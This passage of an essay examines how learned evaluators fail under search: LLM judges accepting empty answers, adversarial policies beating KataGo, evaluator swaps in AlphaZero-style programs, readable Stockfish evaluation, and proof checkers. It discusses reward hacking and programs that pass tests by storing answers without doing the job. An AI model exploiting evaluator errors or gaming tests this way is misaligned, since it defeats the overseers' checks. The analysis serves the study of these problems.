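These are older models, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can reveal little about whether it will accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on 500 real answers agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet it accepted far more empty answers than the smaller 7-billion-parameter judge.

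Asking for reasons and taking a vote of five judgements sometimes made the results worse, raising the smaller judge's acceptance rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on one set of school mathematics problems.

A search over ten normal answers would rarely include one that is just a colon. Training explores far more widely, and so would a search free to try any text. Once either finds an empty answer that scores well, the selection procedure tends to keep it.

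Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to its 160,000 training examples. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a hardened judge similarly reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers over ten training runs, from 655 to 42. The answers it still wrongly accepted included fluent but incorrect mathematics, which is harder for a person to notice than an empty reply.

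### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The clearest evidence from tree search itself concerns KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could query a copy of KataGo's network during training but couldn't see its weights.

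The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this with a written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained again and found a second weakness that no such simple rule covers. KataGo badly misjudges the safety of some large groups of stones that form a ring. The opponent gets KataGo to build such a group and then captures it.

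| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a move can take more than an hour. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helps. Even so, KataGo still loses most of the games to an opponent that human amateurs can beat.

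KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a losing game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo's estimate can stay high many moves after the loss has become unavoidable. Averaging the scores probably didn't help because the ring was present in most of the positions the search examined, so most of the scores contained the same error.

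In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training games. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, to see whether the old design caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project, gives the figures for the December 2023 network.

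| Defence | Search per move | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks KataGo had already faced, and they made new attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an opponent trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, most of the reliable new attacks used another version of the ring. Amateurs can learn to handle all these versions, whereas KataGo's network seems to have learned each one more or less separately.

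### What a failure tells an overseer

An engineer reading KataGo's search logs during these games would have seen scores that indicated an almost certain win. The scores were consistent across the tree, and nothing marked them as unreliable. Comparing the chosen move's lead with the network's usual errors wouldn't have exposed the problem, because engineers would have measured those errors in ordinary games, and the error in these games was far larger.

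After the losses, people could say in a sentence what the evaluator got wrong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that only one contained a ring. A few groups of activations in one layer responded very differently, and retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same groups. The researchers knew where in the network to look because of the failure, and they would have had trouble choosing that comparison without it.

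The description was also useful for prediction. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. Other people beat other leading Go programs in the same way. The description therefore identifies a weakness that people can understand, that several learned evaluators share, and that persists in positions nobody had tested. But it covers only one weakness, and KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone reported it.

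### Attacking the evaluator on purpose

The optimists reasonably reply that if search is so effective at finding an evaluator's mistakes, engineers can run it against the evaluator before anyone relies on the system. A separate evaluator makes this easier, because the attacking program can query it directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that learned attacks could become an important tool for finding weaknesses that years of normal use miss. Zhao and colleagues found new empty responses automatically by searching for phrases similar to ones that had already fooled evaluators. GPT-4o wrongly accepted one of them, "mental process", 16.1% of the time on one set of questions.

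One obstacle is the computing needed to find attacks, which in the nine rounds of Go training was 18 times the amount needed to learn to resist them. Methods that need less computing may help, such as MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a fast way to find, without training an opponent, situations in which game-playing agents fail.

A harder problem is recognizing a mistake when the search finds one. In Go, the rules determine who won, so the attacker can check the evaluator against a written objective. There is no such objective for checking a reward model that scores advice about a barking dog. A search can easily find the highest-scoring advice, but a person has to judge whether it is bad, and a fluent bad answer may mislead that person too.

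Even a successful programme of attacks does not refute the underdetermination argument, since the next evaluator error may be of a kind nobody has searched for. A comment under the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises the open question of whether KataGo has the right concepts with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or makes such a wide range of misjudgements that a new attack is always possible.

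Researchers could distinguish these cases by having two teams attack the same frozen evaluator without sharing results. For example, one team might find 20 distinct weaknesses and the other 15. If 12 are on both lists, the standard method for estimating animal populations from repeated captures gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so the teams have probably found most of them. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimate is 150. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find and some are probably harder than others.

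The teams would then retrain the evaluator and attack it again, recording how much computing it takes to find each new weakness. Testing would be enough for a particular use if the overlap stayed high and the computing required rose well beyond what the finished system will use for search. If new kinds of weakness kept turning up with a similar amount of computing, as new versions of the ring did in Go, engineers would have to limit the search or give the evaluator less to decide.

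## Whether replacing the evaluator replaces the goal

An engineer who finds a serious fault in an evaluator may prefer to replace it. Replacing it would also test where the goal is. If the goal is in the evaluator, a system with a new evaluator and its other networks unchanged should pursue the new goal. If it still pursues the old one, part of the goal must be elsewhere.

The test is easy to pass for a planner like LeWorldModel, which starts from random action sequences and changes course when the user supplies a new goal image. AlphaZero is harder. Suppose the engineer who wanted it to play for draws has now trained a new value network that predicts draws accurately, but has kept the old policy prior, which learned from games played to win. (The two outputs share most of one network, so the engineer would have to run the new network beside the old one.)

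### How a prior can block a new evaluator

Suppose move X is a good winning attempt with a prior of 0.9, and move Y leads to a certain draw but has a prior of 0.01. The search has not tried Y yet, and both moves have a value of 0. The selection rule then depends only on the two bonuses. Both contain c and √N, which cancel, so the search picks Y only when

0.01 > 0.9 / (1 + visits to X)

That takes about 90 simulations. With a budget of 50, the search never tries Y, so the new evaluator never scores the position after Y. The program would still play X even if that position deserved the highest possible score.

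Trying Y once isn't enough either, because the program plays the most visited move. If the new evaluator scores Y at 1 and X at 0, nearly every later simulation goes to Y, but Y needs about 90 of them to overtake X. The program needs roughly 180 simulations in total to play the draw, so AlphaZero's 800 would be more than enough.

The wait also depends on how the score of X compares with the value of an untried move. AlphaZero starts untried moves at 0, according to Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. With c at 1.25 and no other moves to consider, the selection rule gives these results:

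| Average score of X from the new evaluator | Simulations before the search tries Y |
|---|---|
| −0.30 | about 10 |
| 0 | about 90 |
| +0.30 | about 750 |

A new evaluator can quickly turn the program away from a move that scores badly, but the program may take far longer to find a better move when the one it previously favoured scores fairly well.

Engineers can change how the program treats untried moves. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that in the training games for one Leela network, the search treated every untried move at the root as a certain win, so it evaluated each of them at least once. That would bring Y into the tree immediately. But the setting applied only at the root, so the tree could still omit a draw that needs two unusual moves in a row.

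The block can be worse in language-model search, where the model writes the candidate steps, because a growing bonus can't help a step the model hasn't written. If a useful step has a 1% chance of appearing and the program samples ten candidates, the step appears about 10% of the time. An answer that needs three such steps in a row appears less than once in 1,000 searches.

### One evaluator with two priors

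Sandmann and colleagues ran something close to the reverse of the swap test by keeping Leela's value estimates and changing its prior. They had first applied the network's move-selecting part to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would pick if the calculation stopped there. In 8,648 chess puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer preferred a different one.

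Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of the puzzles the final layer ranked a quiet move first. When the researchers shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved about 72% of these puzzles. They conclude that training had given the network a general bias towards safe play, which usually helps but sometimes leads it to reject a winning move.

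They then ran Leela's full search on the puzzles twice, once with the normal prior and once with a prior taken from the second-to-last layer. The value estimates came from the complete network both times.

| Search budget | Puzzles solved with the normal prior | Puzzles solved with the earlier layer's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
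| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The normal prior favours the wrong move in these puzzles, so it scores zero by construction with a budget of 1, when the program plays the prior's top move. The rest of the table is encouraging for the optimists, because the value estimates led the search to the right move in almost every puzzle once the budget was large enough.

A real swap would probably be harder. Both of these priors came from training to win, and the normal one gave the correct move a median probability of 16%, compared with 1% for move Y. A prior trained for a different goal might give the correct move much less probability. The search also needed accurate value estimates for the position after the correct move. In a separate run with the search settings from Leela's training, the search failed to favour the solution in 49 puzzles, mostly because the value network rated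 the winning position as lost.

### Searching without the old prior

The engineer could throw the old prior away and give every move the same probability. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, show why this is risky when a program has also learned its model of the world. They trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing Breakout. For each sequence of actions they measured

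value error = |actual total reward − total reward the model predicts|

with later rewards counting slightly less. They tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four in the other two. The errors grew as the sequences became less likely under the agent's own policy. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

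A program with a new goal has to choose actions that the old program rarely chose, and the old model is least accurate about those actions. More search doesn't solve this, because the search relies on the model to predict where those actions lead.

He and colleagues then let the agents plan with and without the prior. Without it, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the task's true rules. With the prior, the search in the pole task stayed closer to familiar actions and its predictions were more accurate. The prior therefore saved time and kept the search away from the model's worst errors.

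These planning tests scored the leaves with random play inside the model instead of MuZero's value network. They isolate the damage from a bad model but don't show how MuZero would perform with a good new evaluator.

Dropping the prior can hurt performance even when the model is perfect. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave MuZero the real simulator and replaced its usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The value network was then the only learned part that affected the choice, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five possible actions, five simulations are enough to score each action once, but taking the highest-scoring action worked much worse than following the prior with no search.

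Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network made larger errors about actions the policy rarely took. If so, an engineer shouldn't train the new evaluator only on games from the old policy, because the system with the new evaluator will need accurate scores in the positions those games leave out.

### What is left when the search is off

The same study measured how much MuZero gains from searching when it acts. Across eight tasks, agents that searched during training but not afterwards had a median score of 90.3%, on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. In a separate test on seven of the tasks, turning off the search lowered the overall score by 7.4 percentage points. Raising the search budget to 625 simulations also left it 4.7 points below its usual level. Search at decision time helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a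 jointed arm.

Chess networks can also play well without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's policy network reaches a Lichess rating above 2,600 when it evaluates each position just once. They also cite a comparison in which it was at least as strong as a network that Ruoss and colleagues built in 2024 to play without external search. Sandmann and colleagues measured lower but still strong ratings for the same network, between about 2,100 and 2,300 depending on the time limit, in games where it chose its first five moves partly at random.

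An engineer could delete the evaluator and the search from AlphaZero, Leela or MuZero and still have a program that plays to win. These systems train their policies to match the search's visit counts, so training gradually copies the search's results into the policy, along with some of what the old evaluator rewarded.

Search may add little in MuZero's usual tasks because it mostly agrees with the prior. A new evaluator would make the two disagree, so it could still have a large effect. Hamrick and colleagues didn't test this.

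One experiment changed the surroundings but kept the goal. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and then played in new ones. Search with the real simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's training doesn't require the prior and the value network to agree about which moves are good, even though both learn from the same games. Its loss function penalizes errors in the value and errors in the policy separately, and no term compares the two.

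Grupen and colleagues looked for contradictions in noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position against the correct result. AlphaZero learned to play perfectly, but its value network was wrong about many positions, especially those it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Someone who read only the value network would have misunderstood what the program was about to do.

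To measure the disagreement, they turn the value network into a second policy. It looks one move ahead and gives each move a probability based on the value v of the resulting position:

value policy(move) = e^v(after move) / sum of e^v over all legal moves

The disagreement is the KL divergence between AlphaZero's policy, taken from the search's visit counts, and this value policy. Suppose AlphaZero's policy gives two moves, A and B, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the value network scores A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, the value policy is 0.73 and 0.27, and the divergence is 0.09. If the scores are swapped, the divergence rises to 0.89.

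Their remedy has two parts. During training, the program sometimes picks its move from the value policy, so a contradiction between the two affects the games it learns from. It also makes rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of each position and adds to its training data the copy whose value differs most from the original's. The table shows results for two larger games, in late positions the researchers selected because AlphaZero's values were badly wrong there. The value error is squared, so confidently predicting a loss in a won position gives an error of 4.

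| Game | Measure | AlphaZero | With the remedy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 noughts and crosses | Policy–value disagreement | 1.41 | 0.327 | 76% |
| 4×4 noughts and crosses | Value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Connect Four | Policy–value disagreement | 0.975 | 0.425 | 56.5% |
| Connect Four | Value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |

Even a consistent program scores above zero on disagreement, so these figures need careful interpretation. Suppose one of ten moves wins, the other nine lose, and the value network scores all ten correctly. Because values can't go above 1, the value policy gives the winning move only a 45% probability, and a program that always plays that move has a divergence of 0.80. The value errors don't have this problem. Choosing positions where AlphaZero did badly also makes any alternative look better, but the disagreement still fell by about half in ordinary noughts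 and crosses, where the researchers used every position.

Sandmann and colleagues found less conflict in Leela. In 97% of the puzzles it got wrong, its value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. But at the puzzle position itself, the value network also failed to identify the win, giving it an average probability of 21.6%. The two outputs roughly agreed about that position, and the value estimate improved only after the correct move was played.

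These results from small games and one chess network show that the policy can lead to good play where the value network is wrong, so the policy must contain some information about the goal that the value network lacks. They don't show how common such contradictions are in larger systems.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A prior could be a collection of habits, such as developing knights early. It could also compute where moves lead, in which case some of the optimization would still be in the weights. Jenner and colleagues tested this on Leela's policy network without its external search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so that simple habits were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

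The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the correct move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the stronger network on the original position, replacing its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move's probability fell sharply, the network had been using information stored at that square.

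One of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Copying it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. They set to zero one number in this part, out of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe also predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's following move would land, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

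The first two experiments show that the network uses this information, but Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per position and didn't test whether the network compares several. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also gives evidence that the network considers several lines, and finds that the network's look-ahead varies a great deal from position to position.

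This doesn't yet make Leela's network an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network has some of an optimizer's machinery, but none of these studies identifies an internal objective that it uses to score the lines.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected that hand-coding a search would reduce the benefit of a network learning its own. Leela's designers hand-coded a search, and its network still learned to look ahead. This is probably because the network is trained to predict which moves the search will visit most, and looking ahead is a good way to do that. A hand-coded search can therefore make the network more likely to imitate it.

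The claim that the optimizer is now outside the network is only partly right. Anyone can read the tree search in the code, but the prior that guides it comes partly from look-ahead in the network's weights. If a new evaluator rewarded draws, the old network would still compute winning lines and give them high priors.

Finding the look-ahead wouldn't be enough to predict the prior. Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on the puzzles where Leela's final layer discarded the correct move, and found that look-ahead was still working. The network had calculated the right line, but the bias towards safe play overrode it.

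### A direct swap

None of these experiments installs an evaluator for a different goal while keeping everything else the same. Zahavy and colleagues changed the value estimates in a chess search, but training also changed their players' priors. Sandmann and colleagues kept the goal and changed the prior.

Connect Four would be a good game for a direct test. The ordinary game could be compared with a reversed version in which the first player to get four pieces in a row loses. Both versions have the same board and legal moves, and a computer can work out the correct moves in late positions for both. Researchers could train an AlphaZero-style program on each version, with separate networks for the prior and the value. They should include many unusual positions in the value training, so that a failure can't simply come from gaps in the new evaluator's training data.

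They would then build a hybrid that takes its prior from the ordinary game, and its value network and final scores from the reversed one. They would test it in positions where the two versions of the game require different moves, with budgets from 1 to several thousand simulations. For comparison, they would run the complete reversed program and another hybrid that gives every move the same prior.

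If the first hybrid soon matched the complete reversed program, replacing the evaluator would be a practical way to change the goal, at least in a game with written rules. If it kept making fours at 800 simulations while the equal-prior hybrid avoided them, the old prior would be responsible. Researchers could then disable the parts of the old network used for look-ahead, as Jenner and colleagues did, and check whether the hybrid needed less search to change its play.

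The same test on MuZero would also keep the old dynamics model. If the hybrid failed with that model but succeeded with the real rules, it would have failed because the model had learned only what was necessary for pursuing the old goal.

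## Evaluators written to be read, and what they cost

Programmers can write an evaluator that people can read from the start, instead of trying to read a trained one. Chess programmers did this for decades. Stockfish is the engine whose concepts McGrath and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero's network. When its developers stopped writing its evaluator this way, they measured how much strength it gained.

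### The hand-written evaluation in Stockfish

Stockfish's old evaluation adds up points for features that chess players have names for. In the Stockfish 12 source code published by the Linux distribution Debian, most features have one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame.

| Feature | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on a file with no pawns | +48 | +27 |
| Rook on a file with only enemy pawns | +19 | +7 |
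| Rook trapped by its own king | −55 | −13 |
| Passed pawn on the fifth rank | +64 | +70 |
| Passed pawn on the seventh rank | +277 | +260 |

(A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in front of it that could block or capture it. The weights are in the program's own units, not hundredths of a pawn.)

Leaving aside a correction for endgames that are hard to win, the code blends the two weights like this:

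points = middlegame weight × p + endgame weight × (1 − p)

Here p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. Halfway through, a rook on an open file is worth 37.5 points. In the middlegame, moving a trapped rook to an open file removes a 55-point penalty and adds a 48-point bonus, a gain of 103 points from these two terms alone. If the player can no longer castle, the penalty doubles and the gain is 158.

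King safety is harder to follow. For each king, the code adds up a danger score from nearby attackers, weak squares and possible checks, then subtracts 873 if the attacker has no queen. If the danger is above 100, the king's owner loses danger² / 4,096 points in the middlegame. At a danger of 1,200, the loss is 351 points. Without the attacker's queen, the danger would drop to 327 and the loss to 26, even before removing the queen's own attacks from the score.

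To find the invented evaluator's preference for swapping queens, an overseer had to think of testing a position without them. With Stockfish, the overseer can search the code for "queen". One result is the deduction of 873. Another is a comment that the code stops counting space once enough pieces, such as both queens, have left the board. So a player with more space has a reason to keep the queens on, and a reader can learn this without testing any positions.

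A course page from the University of Vermont shows a chess evaluation as a sum of named terms, each calculated for White minus the same term with the colours swapped. An open file therefore counts as much for Black as for White in every position. AlphaZero's value network doesn't guarantee this symmetry, and Grupen and colleagues had to add training to make its scores more consistent across mirrored and colour-swapped positions.

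Stockfish could also print a breakdown of its score for any position, as a table of 13 named terms with each side's points. The program added up these terms to get the score, whereas the reasons a language-model judge writes may not be what produced its score.

But a person reading the code can't tell why the weight is 48 rather than 40, because the developers tuned the weights by playing huge numbers of test games and keeping the changes that won more often. The code shows what the evaluator rewards, but not whether it rewards the right things.

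### A small network takes over

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the same search can use scores from either the network or the existing evaluation. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position instead of expert concepts. It learned from millions of positions to predict the scores that moderately deep searches had given them.

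In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written version, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. It scored about 63% of the available points, a gain of 93 Elo. In 40,000 slower games on more processor threads, it gained 89 Elo. Both versions used the same search, so these results are close to a direct measurement of how much weaker the readable evaluation was at that time.

Stockfish 12 kept both evaluators and chose between them with a written rule. The hand-written code scored positions in which one side was far ahead in material, and the network scored the rest. If the hand-written score came out close despite the material gap, the network rescored the position. Stockfish therefore used the readable evaluator mostly when the result was hardly in doubt.

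The gap later grew to about 250 Elo, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that copies part of the project's documentation. At that gap, the stronger side scores about 81% of the points. Readability doesn't account for the whole gap, because the developers froze the hand-written code in 2020 and kept improving the networks. Nobody knows how strong the old evaluation would be after another three years of work.

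Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, according to Soszynski in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons. The old code made up roughly a quarter of the program but by then added only about 2 Elo. They had hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it hadn't. The Stockfish project's announcement of version 16.1 describes it as the first release with a fully neural evaluation, and the forum thread *Stockfish* dates that release to 24 February 2024.

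One user in the thread about the removal tested Stockfish 16 without its network and still ranked it among the top 14 or 15 engines. A readable evaluator is therefore good enough for nearly anyone who wants chess advice. But Stockfish's developers judge a change mainly by whether it wins more games, and making the evaluator readable doesn't help the engine win.

### Language models that write the evaluator

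Stockfish's evaluation took experts years to write. A language model can now write a game program in minutes, and a tree search can use it straight away.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and the records of five matches. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, applies a move, recognizes the end of the game and determines the result. The researchers' software turned the records into tests and sent any error messages back to the model, which revised the program until it passed or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then played the game with 1,000 simulations per move. The search scored each new leaf with a scoring function if the model had also written one, and otherwise by playing ten games to the end with random moves, so every number in the tree came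 from code that a person could read.

The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them. In nine of the ten, the search beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves. In the five games with no hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and played about as well as a search that used the true rules.

Gemini was sometimes a weak opponent because a player who failed to give a legal move in time lost the game. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the written program still failed roughly a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the model, and the search did well only because Gemini forfeited so often. The results show that readable code plus search can beat a language model's direct play. The researchers didn't compare their system with a trained value network like AlphaZero's, so the results don't show how much playing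 strength is lost by using a readable evaluator instead of a learned one.

The researchers also asked Gemini to write functions for scoring unfinished positions. They had no correct scores to test these against, so they generated several and kept the one that won a tournament. The chosen functions helped in two games and made no clear difference in the others. People can read such a function, but it was selected because it won, as Stockfish's weights were.

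Other researchers have used the same approach. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a small version of GPT-5.4 wrote the rules of Connect Four, and a search using those rules beat the same model's direct play by 29 games to 1. The whole comparison cost less than 14 cents. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the idea to scoring functions for planning problems. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write the game programs, and notes that a search can use a correct program without further training.

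This helps an overseer because the language model finishes its work before the game begins. Its weights may contain all sorts of preferences, but only those that ended up in the program can affect the search, and the overseer can read the program before anyone runs it.

### A missing rule

The program must be correct, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Aguilar Martín studied a small chess-like game with an extra rule: if nobody has captured the enemy general after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones.

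A program without the rule can pass every test drawn from random games. It is also correct on more than 98% of the positions its own search visits. But a search using such a program scored 40.4% against a search using the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides used the true rules.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the chance that no game in the test triggers the rule. If r is 2.5%, that chance is about 36% with 40 games and less than 1% with 200. If r is one in 1,000, it is about 82% with 200 games.

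The language model didn't work out the rule from examples. In ten of the 20 attempts with an incomplete rulebook, the sample happened to include a game that the rule decided, and none of those ten programs passed. Nine of the other ten passed, and the searches that used them scored 34.5%. With a complete rulebook, all 20 programs passed and played almost as well as the true rules.

This mistake is easier to deal with than a fault in a value network, because anyone who knows the game can compare the code with the rules and see what is missing, provided they have the complete rules. The code in this experiment was a faithful translation of an incomplete rulebook, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

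Better tests also help. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín checked a program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. That isn't possible for large games, but engineers can at least test the positions that a competent player reaches. In Beacon, a small game with hidden information, a faulty function for working out the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but the program using it then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

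### Proof checkers and the division of labour

A system can also keep its learned evaluator and use written code only to check the final result. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs this way.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or another program first states the theorem in Lean. At each node of the tree, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics, which are small steps such as splitting a problem into cases. Lean carries out each step and returns what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a part of Lean called the kernel checks the complete proof.

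The same network gives each unfinished proof a value. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a value of −5 means the network predicts that the proof needs five more tactics. If a proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 7 tactics, the target value is −7, not −10, because AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. The value is a learned estimate of difficulty, and it is no more readable than AlphaZero's v.

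But this matters much less than in chess. Suppose the network scores a hopeless line of attack at −2 and the right one at −40. The search will waste time on the hopeless line and may never find the proof. It still can't return a false proof, because the kernel will reject it whatever the network's score (unless the kernel has a bug). In chess, the program has to move long before the game ends, so an overrated position can lead to a bad move. AlphaProof can wait until the kernel accepts a proof, so it can rely on a search in which the rules supply very few of the scores.

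The kernel also changes the effect of stronger search. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n selection on a learned reward eventually made answers worse. With a kernel, more search still gives the network more chances to be wrong, but it also makes finding a proof the kernel will accept more likely. When Hubert and colleagues increased AlphaProof's search from 2 minutes to 12 hours of processor time per problem, its solve rate rose by over 10 percentage points on two sets of competition questions. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, although this took days of computing.

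The learned parts still decide which valid result the search finds. This rarely matters for a proof, since any valid proof establishes the theorem, but it can matter a great deal for a program. Suppose two programs pass the same tests for sorting a customer list, but one also copies the list to another company's server. Which program the search returns then depends on which one the language model wrote first or the evaluator scored higher.

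### Passing the check without doing the job

The kernel guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one that was intended. Suppose engineers want to prove that a control program never opens both gates of a canal lock at once, but the theorem they write in Lean mistakenly assumes that the water level is both above 10 metres and below 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a proof even if the program can open both gates together.

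AlphaProof's training includes many inaccurate translations. A language model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal ones, and Hubert and colleagues used them whether or not they matched the originals. This is harmless in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a problem to practise on. The match mattered for the test problems, so people wrote those formal statements by hand.

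Test suites have larger gaps. If the tests for the sorting program use only three lists, a program can pass by recognizing those lists and returning stored answers. How often this kind of result gets through depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a search tries independent candidates and accepts the first one that passes. If r is the share of candidates that are right and w is the share that are wrong but pass anyway, then

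chance that the accepted result is wrong = w / (w + r)

With w at 0.1%, an easy task where 10% of candidates are right gives a wrong result about 1% of the time. With the same tests, a hard task where only 0.01% are right gives a wrong result about 91% of the time. A weak check can therefore look reliable for years and then fail when people start using it on harder problems. With a sound proof checker and a correct statement, w is 0 and the task's difficulty doesn't matter.

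Code can also be too complicated for its readers. The file containing most of Stockfish 12's evaluation is almost 1,100 lines long, and it calls other files for pawns and material. *Value of pieces*, a post on a chess forum, works through the part that scores combinations of pieces, where every number is visible. It finds that what looks like a full table of pairs is really a triangle, and then asks where the code came from. A language model could easily write an evaluator ten times as long, which people could read line by line and still not be able to say what it rewards overall.

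### Which tasks allow a readable evaluator

A task can have a readable evaluator only if somebody can state the criterion and a program can look up the facts it needs without using a trained network. Chess meets both conditions, because the program has the exact board position. The kitchen robot's task fails the second, because even a readable rule about keeping pans a metre from people would rely on a trained network to find the people.

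| Task | What people can write today | What usually remains learned or unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules, the result and a weaker evaluation of unfinished positions | The strongest evaluation of unfinished positions |
| Formal mathematics | A complete check of the proof | Estimates of difficulty, and whether the statement matches the intended theorem |
| Programming | Tests, and sometimes a full specification | Anything the user wants that the tests leave out |
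| Scheduling vehicles | A formula for delays and missed requests | Passengers' needs that nobody has measured |
| Personal advice | Simple limits, such as length | Whether the advice is good |

Turning more tests into proofs is probably the easiest way to extend this range. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) works on this with a tree search guided by AI agents. Lean's error messages also help because they show where an attempted proof fails. The paper describes an earlier system, APOLLO, that uses these messages to find and repair the failing part.

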